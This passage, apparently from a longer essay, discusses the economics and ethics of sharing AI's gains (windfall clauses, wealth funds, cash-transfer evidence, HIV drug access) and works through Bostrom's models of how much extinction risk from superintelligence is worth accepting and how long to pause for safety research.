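Embryo selection also changes which child is born rather than making any particular child cleverer, so on a person-affecting view the chosen child has gained nothing. The philosopher Julian Savulescu nonetheless argues that parents who can choose easily should choose the child likely to have the best life. Some disability advocates reply that such choices express a low opinion of disabled people and could increase discrimination against them. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that this objection would apply equally to screening embryos for genetic disease, which many clinics already do.

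### Better ranks or better solutions

Some benefits of a sharper mind are what economists call positional, meaning that their value depends on other people going without. Suppose 100 people compete for 10 jobs, and each pays $1,000 for a drug that raises all their test scores equally. The same 10 people get the jobs, and the group is $100,000 poorer. If enhancement were purely positional, society would gain nothing and lose whatever people spent on it.

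Bostrom and Sandberg argue that most mental abilities, such as a good memory, are worth having even if everyone has them. And if a drug helps one person think clearly enough to find a cheaper malaria treatment, people who never took the drug benefit too. They cite an estimate that one extra IQ point goes with 2.1 per cent more income for men and 3.6 per cent more for women. But income figures don't distinguish between earning more by producing more and earning more by getting a job that someone else would have done just as well.

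Advanced AI could change the balance between the shared benefits of better human thinking and the advantage it gives individuals over others. If machines did most of the problem-solving, a slightly cleverer researcher would add less to what everyone shares, while people would still compete for status and scarce positions. Good human judgement would still benefit others wherever people had to decide what the machines should do or notice when they were wrong.

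Unequal access is a worry only for enhancements that work, and its seriousness depends largely on price. A pill as cheap as caffeine could spread to almost everyone, while IVF with genetic testing would go mainly to people who can pay for it. Drugs might even narrow gaps in ability, since some studies find they help weaker performers most. AI tools don't always do this. The business assistant in Kenya helped strong owners and harmed weak ones, and the students who gain most from a chatbot may be those with the discipline not to copy from it. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest treating access like public libraries or basic education, with subsidies for people who would otherwise miss out. They also think the rules on medicines can themselves create inequality, when only well-informed and well-connected people can find a doctor willing to prescribe an enhancer.

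People could also come under pressure to enhance themselves. If passengers preferred airlines whose pilots took alertness drugs, a pilot who refused might struggle to find work even if no law required the drugs. Bostrom and Sandberg compare this to literacy, which changes the brain and which modern societies more or less force on everyone, with few complaints. The comparison suits AI tools, which people can stop using, better than drugs and implants, which can have medical side effects and leave a person dependent on a company for the next dose or repair.

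## Ways to share the gains and make them last

If AI produced enough wealth, its owners could share it at almost no cost to themselves. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine an economy so large that 5 per cent of it would give every person on Earth $40,000 a year and excellent health care. World output would have to double about six times, to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 level. That would take about 140 years at 3 per cent annual growth, or about 23 years at the 20 per cent that Amodei hopes for in poor countries.

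In a world that rich, whether the owners gave anything would matter much more than whether they gave a lot. A poor country changes very little by giving away 0.1 per cent of its output, but an extremely rich one might end poverty everywhere with that share, and raising the gift to 10 per cent would add much less. Bostrom and colleagues call this small degree of generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the symbol mathematicians use for a very small quantity. They also think everyone is owed a share. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would be exposed to the danger from superintelligence, so in fairness she should get some of the benefit if it goes well.

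The argument holds only if whoever controls the surplus cares at least slightly about other people and has no reason to want them poor. A ruler who keeps his subjects poor so that they depend on him won't stop just because feeding them has become cheap. It also depends on the owners eventually having enough for themselves. Two rival states that put every extra dollar into weapons would never be willing to spare 5 per cent.

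The world can already afford to end extreme poverty and hasn't done so. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) note in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations foreign aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income. Even if AI makes giving more affordable, countries may not give more.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest having many people with different values shape the future, so that at least some of them are generous. Suppose each powerful actor has a 30 per cent chance of being slightly generous. If a single actor controls everything, the poor have a 30 per cent chance of getting help. If ten actors share control and each one's generosity is independent of the others', the chance that at least one is generous is 97 per cent. The chance would be much lower if all ten were companies answering to the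 same investors.

### The windfall clause

Companies may find it easier to promise to share very large profits before they earn them. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies commit now to donating part of any profits too large to earn without a transformative breakthrough in AI. The share depends on the size of a company's profits relative to world output. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits within its band. The middle column of the table uses a world output of $120 trillion, close to the present level.

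| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in dollars | Share of profit in this band to donate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 per cent | Up to $120 billion | 0 per cent |
| 0.1 to 1 per cent | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1 per cent |
| 1 to 10 per cent | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20 per cent |
| Over 10 per cent | Over $12 trillion | 50 per cent |

Under this schedule, the clause would raise very little until AI had transformed the economy. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a profit of about $130 billion in 2025, which would just put it in the second band. It would owe 1 per cent of the last $10 billion, or $100 million, less than a thousandth of its profit. A company that made a profit of $3 trillion would owe about $371 billion. Ending extreme poverty would cost an estimated $318 billion a year, and for a single company to owe that much, it would have to make a profit of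 about $2.7 trillion, 21 times Alphabet's.

The promise costs companies little today because any one of them is unlikely to make that much. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. They estimate the present cost of its promise at $649 million, about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. Their stated discount rate of 10 per cent actually gives a cost nearer $1 billion, which a large company could still afford.

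The low expected cost also helps make the promise legal. American directors must act in their company's interest, and courts judge a decision by what the directors could have known when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at only $100 million. The options eventually brought him over $5 billion, which nobody could have counted on at the time.

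Making a company keep its promise would be harder. If it broke the contract, a court might award damages instead of ordering it to do what it had promised (specific performance). *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, written by a law student, therefore suggests that companies promise a unique class of shares, because courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something the other side can't buy elsewhere. Someone would still need the money and the legal right to sue what might be the richest company in history.

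A company could also avoid the higher rates by splitting up. If the company with $3 trillion in profit became ten companies with $300 billion each, each would owe $1.8 billion, for a total of $18 billion instead of $371 billion. The contract would have to count related companies as one and stop them from hiding profits by overpaying one another. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that careful drafting can't stop every company determined to cheat.

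Competitors that don't sign are a problem even if every signatory is honest. Suppose investors can back either of two companies, each with a 10 per cent chance of making $3 trillion. The expected profit is $300 billion at the company that hasn't signed and $263 billion at the one that has, so the non-signatory can offer investors 14 per cent more. A commenter on the forum post *FHI Report* adds that lower returns could lead a company to sell off or abandon risky projects even if it signed voluntarily. The obvious remedy is to get all the leading companies to sign together, preferably before any is clearly ahead.

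Signing a windfall clause early might also make AI safer. Companies in a race may neglect safety to win, and agreeing to share the winner's profits gives them less reason to. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses a model to show that an early clause can in theory guarantee full safety and still leave every company better off on average. This result holds only if no company has a clear lead yet, since a company that expects to win has more to lose by sharing.

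A tax would solve the problem of competitors who don't sign the clause, at least within one country. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but the clause needs only individual companies' consent and can send money abroad. They suggest reducing what a company owes under the clause if its taxes are already high.

OpenAI once had a similar arrangement. It capped investors' returns, and anything above the cap was to go to its non-profit parent. In 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares for the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which received about 26 per cent of the company. The Foundation gets more shares if the company reaches a valuation milestone, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*.

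The change matters most if the company does extremely well. Suppose the cap let investors keep the first $1 trillion. If the company produced $1 trillion, the non-profit would get nothing under the cap and $260 billion from a 26 per cent stake. If it produced $5 trillion, the non-profit would get $4 trillion under the cap and $1.3 trillion from the stake. The new arrangement is therefore better for the public if OpenAI is moderately successful, but much worse if it makes the extreme profits the windfall clause is meant for.

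### Sharing resources, access or profits

Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), consider three things that AI companies and their governments could share: money, the resources for building AI, and access to finished systems. The table compares them.

| What people share | Cost to the giver | Security risk | Recipient's independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources, such as chips, data and training | High, because chips and skilled people are scarce | Highest, because recipients could build dangerous systems | Potentially the greatest, if recipients have everything they need |
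| Access to AI systems | Fairly low per user, but large across a whole country | Lower if the company controls access, higher if anyone can download the model | Low with a company's service, higher with a downloadable model |
| Profits | Whatever the giver pays | Low | Free to choose how to spend, but with no say over AI itself |

Security and independence often conflict. A rich country can lend computing power over the internet and cut off anyone who misuses it. This makes lending safer than giving chips away, but the country could also threaten to cut people off to get its way in an unrelated dispute. Nobody can take back a model once it has been downloaded, which protects a clinic from losing access but also lets a criminal keep using it.

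Chips are also of little use without people who know how to use them and enough electricity to run them, so Dennis and colleagues think that sharing only one resource may achieve little. They suggest that several countries could share a pool of computing power, as European states share the particle physics laboratory CERN.

Access can help people sooner because they don't need to build anything, but cost is still an obstacle. In early 2025, a year of ChatGPT's $20 monthly subscription cost $240, at least a fifth of average annual income in a low-income country. OpenAI could charge less there, as Netflix does, although people in rich countries might disguise their location to get the lower price. *Built for broad benefit* (2026), by Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, sets the more ambitious goal of giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI", but doesn't include a price or a date.

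Sharing may also be unnecessary if markets spread AI anyway. Dennis and colleagues point out that people in over 150 countries have downloaded free models and that prices are falling quickly. This is a good reason to spend public money on things companies won't provide, such as power lines and internet connections in poor villages. Clare, Manning and Dennis add in their summary of the GovAI report that defensive tools, such as AI that detects new pandemics, are among the safest things to share.

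*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, by Oxford researchers (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), combines three aims: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. This resembles the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and were promised help with nuclear power. Such a deal gives poorer countries leverage because richer ones need their cooperation. But it works only if the benefits arrive, and countries that agree to limits first may lose that leverage. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* warns that relying on the United States or China could exclude most other countries from the benefits at first and from decisions about AI later.

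### Public wealth funds and taxes

A government that owns shares in AI companies can collect dividends, sell some of the shares each year, and pay the money to citizens, without relying on the companies' promises. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund of this kind in April 2026, according to Energy Connects' *OpenAI Advocates Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending for New AI Era*.

*El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, by Hill and Menke, attributes to Altman a proposal for six large American companies to each give the government 5 per cent of their shares, worth about $800 billion in total. If the shares rose by 10 per cent a year and the government sold a tenth of the original holding each year, it would raise about $1.4 trillion over ten years and then have no shares left. Hill and Menke prefer a permanent fund like Norway's, which is worth $2.2 trillion and contributes more to the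 national budget than oil does.

A permanent fund can spend only what it earns after inflation. At 4 per cent a year, $800 billion would yield $32 billion, or about $94 for each American and less than $4 for each person in the world. As long as returns held up, a fund of about $8 trillion, half the value of the same six companies, would yield the estimated $318 billion a year needed to end extreme poverty. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50 per cent tax on AI companies' shares, though for the benefit of Americans. A tax that size would itself lower the value of the shares.

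The fund's managers would also have to decide how much to invest in AI companies. AI shares would act as insurance, since they should rise most if AI takes over people's work. But a fund that owns only AI shares could lose much of its value in a crash. The American government's stake in the chip maker Intel, for example, fell from as much as $61 billion to roughly $41 billion in a few weeks, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Norway owns small parts of thousands of companies, which is safer but provides less insurance against AI taking over people's work.

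Timing also affects how much political resistance a fund meets. Noema's *Here’s How To Share AI’s Future Wealth* argues for "predistribution", giving people capital and education early instead of trying to tax fortunes after they exist. CIP's *Predistribution over Redistribution* offers this as an alternative to the windfall clause. People who already own part of the economy also have less need to trust a future donor.

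Taxes can raise money without anyone buying shares. If capital earned 40 per cent of world income, a 0.75 per cent tax on that income would raise 0.3 per cent of world output, which is what ending extreme poverty would cost. But income from capital can move abroad more easily than workers can, so governments would have to cooperate.

A tax on computing might be easier to collect, because data centres are large and hard to hide. But it would fall most heavily on companies that use a lot of computing, even if they make little profit. Suppose two companies each have sales of $100 million. One spends $80 million on computing and makes $20 million in profit, while the other spends $20 million and makes $80 million. A 10 per cent tax on computing would take 40 per cent of the first company's profit and only 2.5 per cent of the second's. It would also tax a hospital or charity that made no profit.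 A tax on very high profits would come closer to taxing the surplus that people want to share.

### What people do with cash

Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000, from a fund built on oil revenue. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with similar states and found no overall change in employment, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. One reason may be that people spent their dividends locally, which created jobs and offset any drop in the number of people who wanted to work.

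Alaska also shows that a permanent fund doesn't guarantee a permanent dividend. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the payments. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half to help close a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that he had the power to do so.

In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly has tested three ways to pay people in extreme poverty. Adults in some villages get about 75 cents a day for 12 years, while those in others got the same daily amount for two years or about $500 at once. After two years, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues found no overall fall in how much people worked, though many moved from wage labour to running their own businesses. People promised 12 years of payments had built up their businesses more than those whose payments were about to end, although both groups had received the same amount so far.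 People can plan around money they expect to keep getting, so a lasting benefit can be worth more even in its first two years.

The results from the United States are less encouraging. OpenResearch, a non-profit that Altman helped fund, gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues found that the larger payments led people to work one to two hours less a week and earn roughly $1,500 to $2,000 less a year. Recipients felt less stressed in the first year, but the improvement didn't last.

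Recipients who work less may value the time more than the lost pay. Their working less makes a scheme more expensive while the economy depends on human work, but that cost would shrink if AI could do the work instead. None of these programmes shows what would happen if everyone got enough to live on. Paying every American $12,000 a year, the amount paid in the OpenResearch trial, would cost about $4 trillion annually, and a fund that paid out 4 per cent a year would need about $100 trillion to cover it.

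### What companies and governments have promised and paid

Very little money from AI has reached the public through these schemes. OpenAI and the White House had discussed a donated stake of 1 to 5 per cent for over a year, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, notes that this could create regulatory conflicts, since the government would profit from a company it is supposed to regulate. When *Time* asked Trump whether the government would take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might" (CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*). A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had held no such talks.

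The table separates promises from payments.

| Who | What | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion, initially for health and for making society more resilient to AI | It announced $40.5 million in grants to American non-profits in December 2025 |
| OpenAI | 1 to 5 per cent of its shares for the US government | Talks only |
| Anthropic's founders | 80 per cent of their wealth | A personal pledge |
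| OpenAI, Anthropic and AMD | Over $1 billion for American research | An announcement in October 2026 |
| US government | A 9.9 per cent stake in Intel | It paid $8.9 billion and owns the shares |

The research money is for the Genesis Mission, a Trump administration programme. The Russian-language report *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026) describes a computing network that would link more than 14 institutions in ten south-eastern states. In GovAI's terms this is sharing resources, but the recipients are researchers in one of the world's richest countries.

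The Intel stake is the only large transfer of ownership in the table, and taxpayers paid for it. Mint counts 43 deals since early 2025 in which the American government has taken shares or the right to buy them, for about $30 billion in total. Analysts say the legal authority for many of these deals is untested. The government has no fund that pays the gains to citizens, so an American without savings benefits only if the money improves public services or lowers taxes.

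### How HIV medicines reached poor countries

HIV treatment shows how long a life-saving discovery can take to reach the people who need it most. In 1996 doctors showed that a combination of drugs could turn a fatal infection into a manageable one. The drugs cost at least $10,000 a year per patient, and most people with HIV lived in countries where hardly anyone could pay that.

The price fell when other companies began to make the same drugs. India didn't grant patents on medicines themselves until 2005, so Indian manufacturers could legally copy them. In 2001 one of them, Cipla, offered a three-drug combination for $350 a year. At that price, $1 billion could treat nearly 2.9 million people for a year, compared with 100,000 at the old price. Large orders and more competition later brought the price of standard treatment below $45.

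Even at low prices, someone had to pay for the drugs. The Global Fund, which finances treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, began work in 2002, and the American government launched its own HIV programme the next year. Even so, the World Health Organization estimated that at the end of 2003, seven years after the discovery, only about 400,000 of the some 6 million people in developing countries who needed treatment were getting it. It took until 2016 for more than half of all people with HIV to get treatment.

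Governments also caused some of the delay. South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, questioned whether HIV caused AIDS, and his government was slow to provide the drugs. Researchers at Harvard estimated that more than 330,000 people died as a result between 2000 and 2005. Even if an AI company lowered its prices, people could still go without the technology where their government distrusted it or had no clinics to use it in.

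Lenacapavir, a newer drug, has reached poor countries on much better terms. An injection every six months protects people against HIV, and none of the 2,134 young women who received it in one African trial became infected. The drug's maker, Gilead, charges about $28,000 a year for it in the United States. In October 2024, eight months before American regulators approved the drug for prevention, Gilead gave six manufacturers royalty-free licenses to make it for 120 mostly poorer countries. Two of them have agreed to sell it for about $40 a year from 2027.

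If they keep to that schedule, poor countries will have waited about two years for cheap supplies. In the meantime, the Global Fund and the American government plan to buy enough from Gilead for 2 million people over three years. The licence still leaves out some middle-income countries, including Brazil and Peru, where people took part in trials of the drug.

Gilead agreed to these terms before it had earned anything from selling the drug for prevention, much as the windfall clause would have companies promise profits before they earn them. But the licence has an advantage over a pledge of money because it lets other manufacturers produce the drug. The closest equivalent in AI is a model that anyone can download and run. It brings prices down in the same way, but it is much easier to misuse than a medicine that prevents HIV.

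### Which gains would last

Sharing the gains once is easier than making sure people keep them. The table shows what each kind of gain depends on.

| Gain | What it needs to continue | How people could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| An eradicated disease | Very little, beyond watching for its return | An accident or attack releases the germ |
| Public knowledge, such as the recipe for an unpatented drug | People who can use it and factories that can make it | Skills or suppliers disappear |
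| An endowment | Returns that cover its payments | Bad investments, or a government that spends the capital |
| Foreign aid or a yearly cash payment | A new budget every year | A single vote or order |
| Cheap access to a company's AI | The company's consent | A price rise or a withdrawal |

HIV treatment is a gain that people can lose quickly, because patients need the drugs for life. When the American government froze most foreign aid in January 2025, clinics in several countries closed or cut their services, even though the medicines were as cheap and effective as before. A cure would be a more secure gain than a treatment, and eradicating the virus would be more secure still. If AI makes possible both a cheap daily pill and a single-dose cure, the two might save the same number of lives in the first year, but only people who had taken the cure would stay protected if funding were later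 cut.

Countries differ in their ability to tax AI profits. A government can usually tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a taxable presence in the country, and most of the companies that would earn a windfall are based in the United States or China. Kenya, for example, could tax what its citizens spend on American AI, but those citizens would bear part of the tax. Until poorer countries can tax the windfall or own part of it, their share depends on voters and shareholders in other countries.

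Owning shares gives people a stronger claim than a pledge does, because they don't have to persuade the company to be generous every year. But shares need protection from dilution. If a company issues a fifth more shares, a 5 per cent stake shrinks to 4.2 per cent unless its owner gets some of the new ones. Alaska's residents could vote and go to court, and they still lost half of a year's dividend. To protect the poorest countries, an international fund would also need rules that its richest members can't change on their own.

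Some of the money should go to things that complement AI, such as electricity and clinics, because they are useful even without it. If a company withdrew its medical model from a village, people there would still have electricity and a nurse.

An endowment can last indefinitely if it pays out no more than it earns, but it must also allow for inflation and population growth to keep each person's share from shrinking. If it earns 5 per cent a year after inflation and the number of recipients grows by 1 per cent a year, it can pay out about 4 per cent. Eradicating a disease also produces a lasting benefit, and one that doesn't depend on investment returns. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and every child born since then has benefited, whether or not their government could afford a vaccine.

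## How much risk are earlier benefits worth?

Even a permanent cure can't help people who die before it arrives. If advanced AI will bring cures, delaying it will mean more deaths, but if it might also kill everyone, using the delay to make it safer could save lives. On the impersonal view, safety matters so much more than speed that even a very long delay would be acceptable. People now alive can't wait that long. In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom works out when they should want superintelligence to arrive.

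### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as opponents often do. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live a few more months, with a small risk of death each day that adds up. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but if it succeeds, it will bring many healthy years. The patient could also wait for a better surgeon, but might die waiting. Bostrom responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence by saying that everyone will die anyway if nobody does.

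That is true only of people now alive. Humanity as a whole isn't dying of old age, because children replace their parents. Bostrom therefore takes a person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later work. He also says his results don't by themselves support any particular policy.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left and that superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

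(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 per cent. The table shows how the limit changes with the length and quality of life after a successful launch. The middle row, which isn't in Bostrom's paper, adds the 75 years people would gain if lifespans doubled to 150, as Amodei expects.

| Years left after success | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
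| 60 | 33 per cent | 67 per cent | 93 per cent |
| 115 | 65 per cent | 83 per cent | 97 per cent |
| 1,400 | 97 per cent | 99 per cent | 99.7 per cent |

If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest tolerable risk would be 33 per cent. The limit also depends on how likely the treatments are to work. If survivors had a 10 per cent chance of living another 1,400 years and otherwise lived another 40, the limit would be 77 per cent. If the chance were 1 per cent, the limit would fall to 25 per cent.

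Readers of the paper objected that the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary. Bostrom agreed that it was, to some extent, and said he had chosen it to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. The exact figure matters much less if people value distant years less. If each year counts for 3 per cent less than the one before, the limit falls from 97 to 44 per cent, and extending life to a million years would raise it only to 45 per cent.

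### How long to wait for safer AI

Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer. Bostrom assumes that their work cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while 2.5 per cent of people die each year. In his model, people should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after it, and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. Above that level, another year of research saves more expected life than the year's deaths cost.

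If research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, people should launch when it reaches about 19 per cent. Starting from 50 per cent, that takes 9.4 years. If research halves the risk every year, they should wait until it is about 3 per cent, which takes only 3.9 years. But if research cuts the risk by 1 per cent a year, they should launch at any risk below 69 per cent, so at 50 per cent they should launch immediately.

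That last result is hard to accept, because it means people should take a greater risk when safety research is going badly. It makes sense only if everyone's alternative is to die within a few decades and nothing else matters. But when the starting risk is extremely high and research makes no progress, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

The next table shows how other considerations change the best delay when research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year. Each row includes the changes in the rows above it.

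| What the model includes | Starting risk of 20 per cent | 50 per cent | 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted by 3 per cent a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after success | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Caution about gambling with one's life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

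Discounting lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of the centuries people might gain more than the value of the years they might lose. A better life after the launch shortens the wait, but only up to a point, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy that life. The last row reflects Bostrom's observation that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Even in this more cautious version, if the risk of killing everyone started at 50 per cent, the best plan would be to launch when it had fallen to 21 per cent.

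The assumed death rate of 2.5 per cent also overstates the harm of waiting in the short run. It gives the right average lifespan, but it applies the same rate every year, whereas most people die old. In the model, 22 per cent of people die within ten years. At today's rate of about 0.75 per cent a year, about 7 per cent would, or somewhat more as the group aged. With the lower rate, the 9.4-year wait in the first row would become about 20 years. Since death rates would rise during that wait, the best delay is probably between the two.

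### Why a pause might work best near the end

Safety research might speed up once researchers can study a system with artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead of weaker ones. They could test it in confinement and use it to help with their research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress, followed by a slowdown as the easy improvements run out. In his scenarios, research cuts the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 or 10 per cent for five more years, and 2 per cent after that.

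In one scenario, AGI is five years away and research cuts the risk by 5 per cent a year until it arrives, so a risk that starts at 50 per cent falls to about 39 per cent. Bostrom finds that the best pause would then last 1.3 years and bring the risk down to about 20 per cent. Another year of pausing would lower it by only one more percentage point. In many scenarios, his strategy, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", would also speed up development before AGI so that researchers could start the most productive period sooner.

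The case for hurrying first and pausing later depends on the assumed burst of progress. Researchers might instead find, for example, that a more capable system is better at hiding its faults. A late pause also requires someone willing and able to stop when the technology is most valuable. Bostrom thinks a leading company could safely use up its lead by pausing, but he estimates current leads at a few months. A pause of 1.3 years would therefore probably need an agreement between rivals.

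Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Research could move to less careful countries or into military programmes. Chips could keep improving during the pause, so that AI leapt ahead afterwards. A temporary ban could become permanent, or governments could build an oppressive system to enforce it. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but he doesn't estimate how likely any of these outcomes is.

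If medicine improved enough without AGI, people would lose much less by waiting. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years. They might then prefer to wait 50 years before launching AGI, since most of them could expect to live that long. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is decades away, but again he gives no probability.

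### What a year's delay would have to achieve

A simpler calculation, which isn't in Bostrom's paper, starts from his figure of 170,000 deaths a day. That is 62 million a year, or 0.75 per cent of the world's population. If superintelligence would have prevented all these deaths, 62 million people die because of a year's delay. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points saves the same number on average, so a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than that.

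When the risk is high, a smaller cut is enough, because an earlier launch would probably have killed those 62 million people anyway. If d is the share of people who die during the delay and p is the risk of launching now, the cut needed is

d × (1 − p) / (1 − d)

| Risk of launching now | Cut needed, percentage points | Share of the risk that research must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.75 | 75 per cent |
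| 5 per cent | 0.72 | 14 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 0.60 | 3 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 0.38 | Less than 1 per cent |

A year's delay is therefore worthwhile at a risk of 20 per cent even if safety research progresses slowly, but at 1 per cent it is worthwhile only if researchers can remove most of the risk within the year.

The calculation assumes that the treatments would save everyone immediately, including people who would have died in accidents, and that each person saved would gain as many years as anyone else. It also assumes that delaying AI by a year would delay the treatments by a year. All three assumptions make delay look more harmful than it probably is. Clinical trials, for instance, could hold up the treatments no matter when AI arrived. If the treatments gave each of the 62 million people only ten more years, cutting the risk by about 0.2 percentage points would be enough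 to justify the delay.

Other assumptions understate the harm of delay. The calculation leaves out poverty and illness that AI might relieve sooner, and dangers such as war or pandemics that it might help prevent. But it also leaves out future generations, who would have much more to gain from a safer launch.

### People the treatments never reach

Someone who never gets the treatments has 40 years left even if the launch succeeds. If AI offers only treatments, that person shares the risk of death and gains nothing, so the highest risk worth taking for them is zero.

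An average can hide this. Suppose the treatments reach half of humanity, who then live another 1,400 years, while everyone else lives another 40. The average is 720 years, so launching raises average life expectancy at any risk below 94 per cent. At a risk of 90 per cent, more than 4 billion people would face a 90 per cent chance of death with no possible benefit. This calculation also goes beyond Bostrom's paper, which models everyone as gaining the same number of extra years.

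Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off is a reason to launch sooner. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain, and the old and sick are also less able to wait. He finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though populations in poor countries are younger.

His conclusion holds only if the treatments reach those people in time, and HIV medicines took many years to reach most patients in poor countries. If a cure for ageing took 15 years to reach a poor village, an early launch would not bring it in time for a villager with ten years left to live. Giving priority to the worst off would then favour more caution, or an agreement on access before the launch. The villager might still benefit from cheaper food or a lower chance of war, so some risk could be worth taking.

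Some people think that dying before about 70 is bad but that living far beyond that age adds little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and accepts that it would justify a much longer wait, since young people would have more to lose and old people less to gain. He rejects it because much of what makes old age unattractive is poor health, which the treatments are supposed to cure. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

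### How much risk greater wealth is worth

Most of Bostrom's results depend on people living longer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones studies how much risk people should take when AI mainly makes them richer. In Jones's model, as Bostrom summarizes it, a planner decides how many years to run an AI system that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year.

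In a simplified example, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, each year of running it carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction, and a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in that year. Because the growth rate is ten times the risk, running AI for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them, so a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. Eventually it is worth ten times as much, and they should stop running AI.

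How soon they should stop depends on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls. Under the logarithmic rule, doubling a person's income halves the value of the next dollar. Under steeper rules, it cuts that value to a quarter or an eighth. The last column shows the greatest one-off risk worth taking for unlimited wealth if lifespans stay the same.

| Value of a dollar when income doubles | Years to run AI | Total risk over those years | Greatest risk for unlimited wealth |
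|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 40 | 33 per cent | Any risk below 100 per cent |
| A quarter | 4.5 | 4 per cent | 14 per cent |
| An eighth | 2.4 | 2 per cent | 8 per cent |

Under the logarithmic rule, people would accept a one in three chance of extinction to become about 55 times richer. If the value of a dollar fell only somewhat faster as people got richer, they would stop within five years. Economists disagree about which rule fits people best, so this model can't yield a single answer either.

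Longer life changes the result because extra years, unlike extra money, keep their value. If every year counted equally, doubling a person's remaining life from 40 to 80 years would be worth a risk of up to 50 per cent under any of the three rules. This is why Jones finds that people should tolerate far more risk if AI also reduces mortality. The case for hurrying therefore depends mainly on medicine, at least for people who already have enough to live on. Poor people have more to gain from growth, provided they get a share of it.

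### Consent, children and future generations

A surgeon needs the patient's consent, and in *Full speed ahead!* the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He doesn't insist that everyone agree, because that would amount to a ban.

Bostrom responded to a similar complaint on the forum where he posted the paper. He said that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that studying the trade-offs can help whoever has to decide. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but developing superintelligence would be like a single operation that decides the fate of billions of patients. Even a majority vote would let some people gamble with the lives of others, who might be younger, healthier or less likely to get the treatments.

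Another complaint is that the paper reduces people's interests to years of healthy life. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit wrote on the forum that people also want their children to live happily, the world to continue, and their surroundings to make sense. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting, while concern for ageing parents favours hurrying, so the two roughly cancel out. His reply covers only living relatives. Haggstrom also cares about later generations, and points out that the analysis leaves this concern out.

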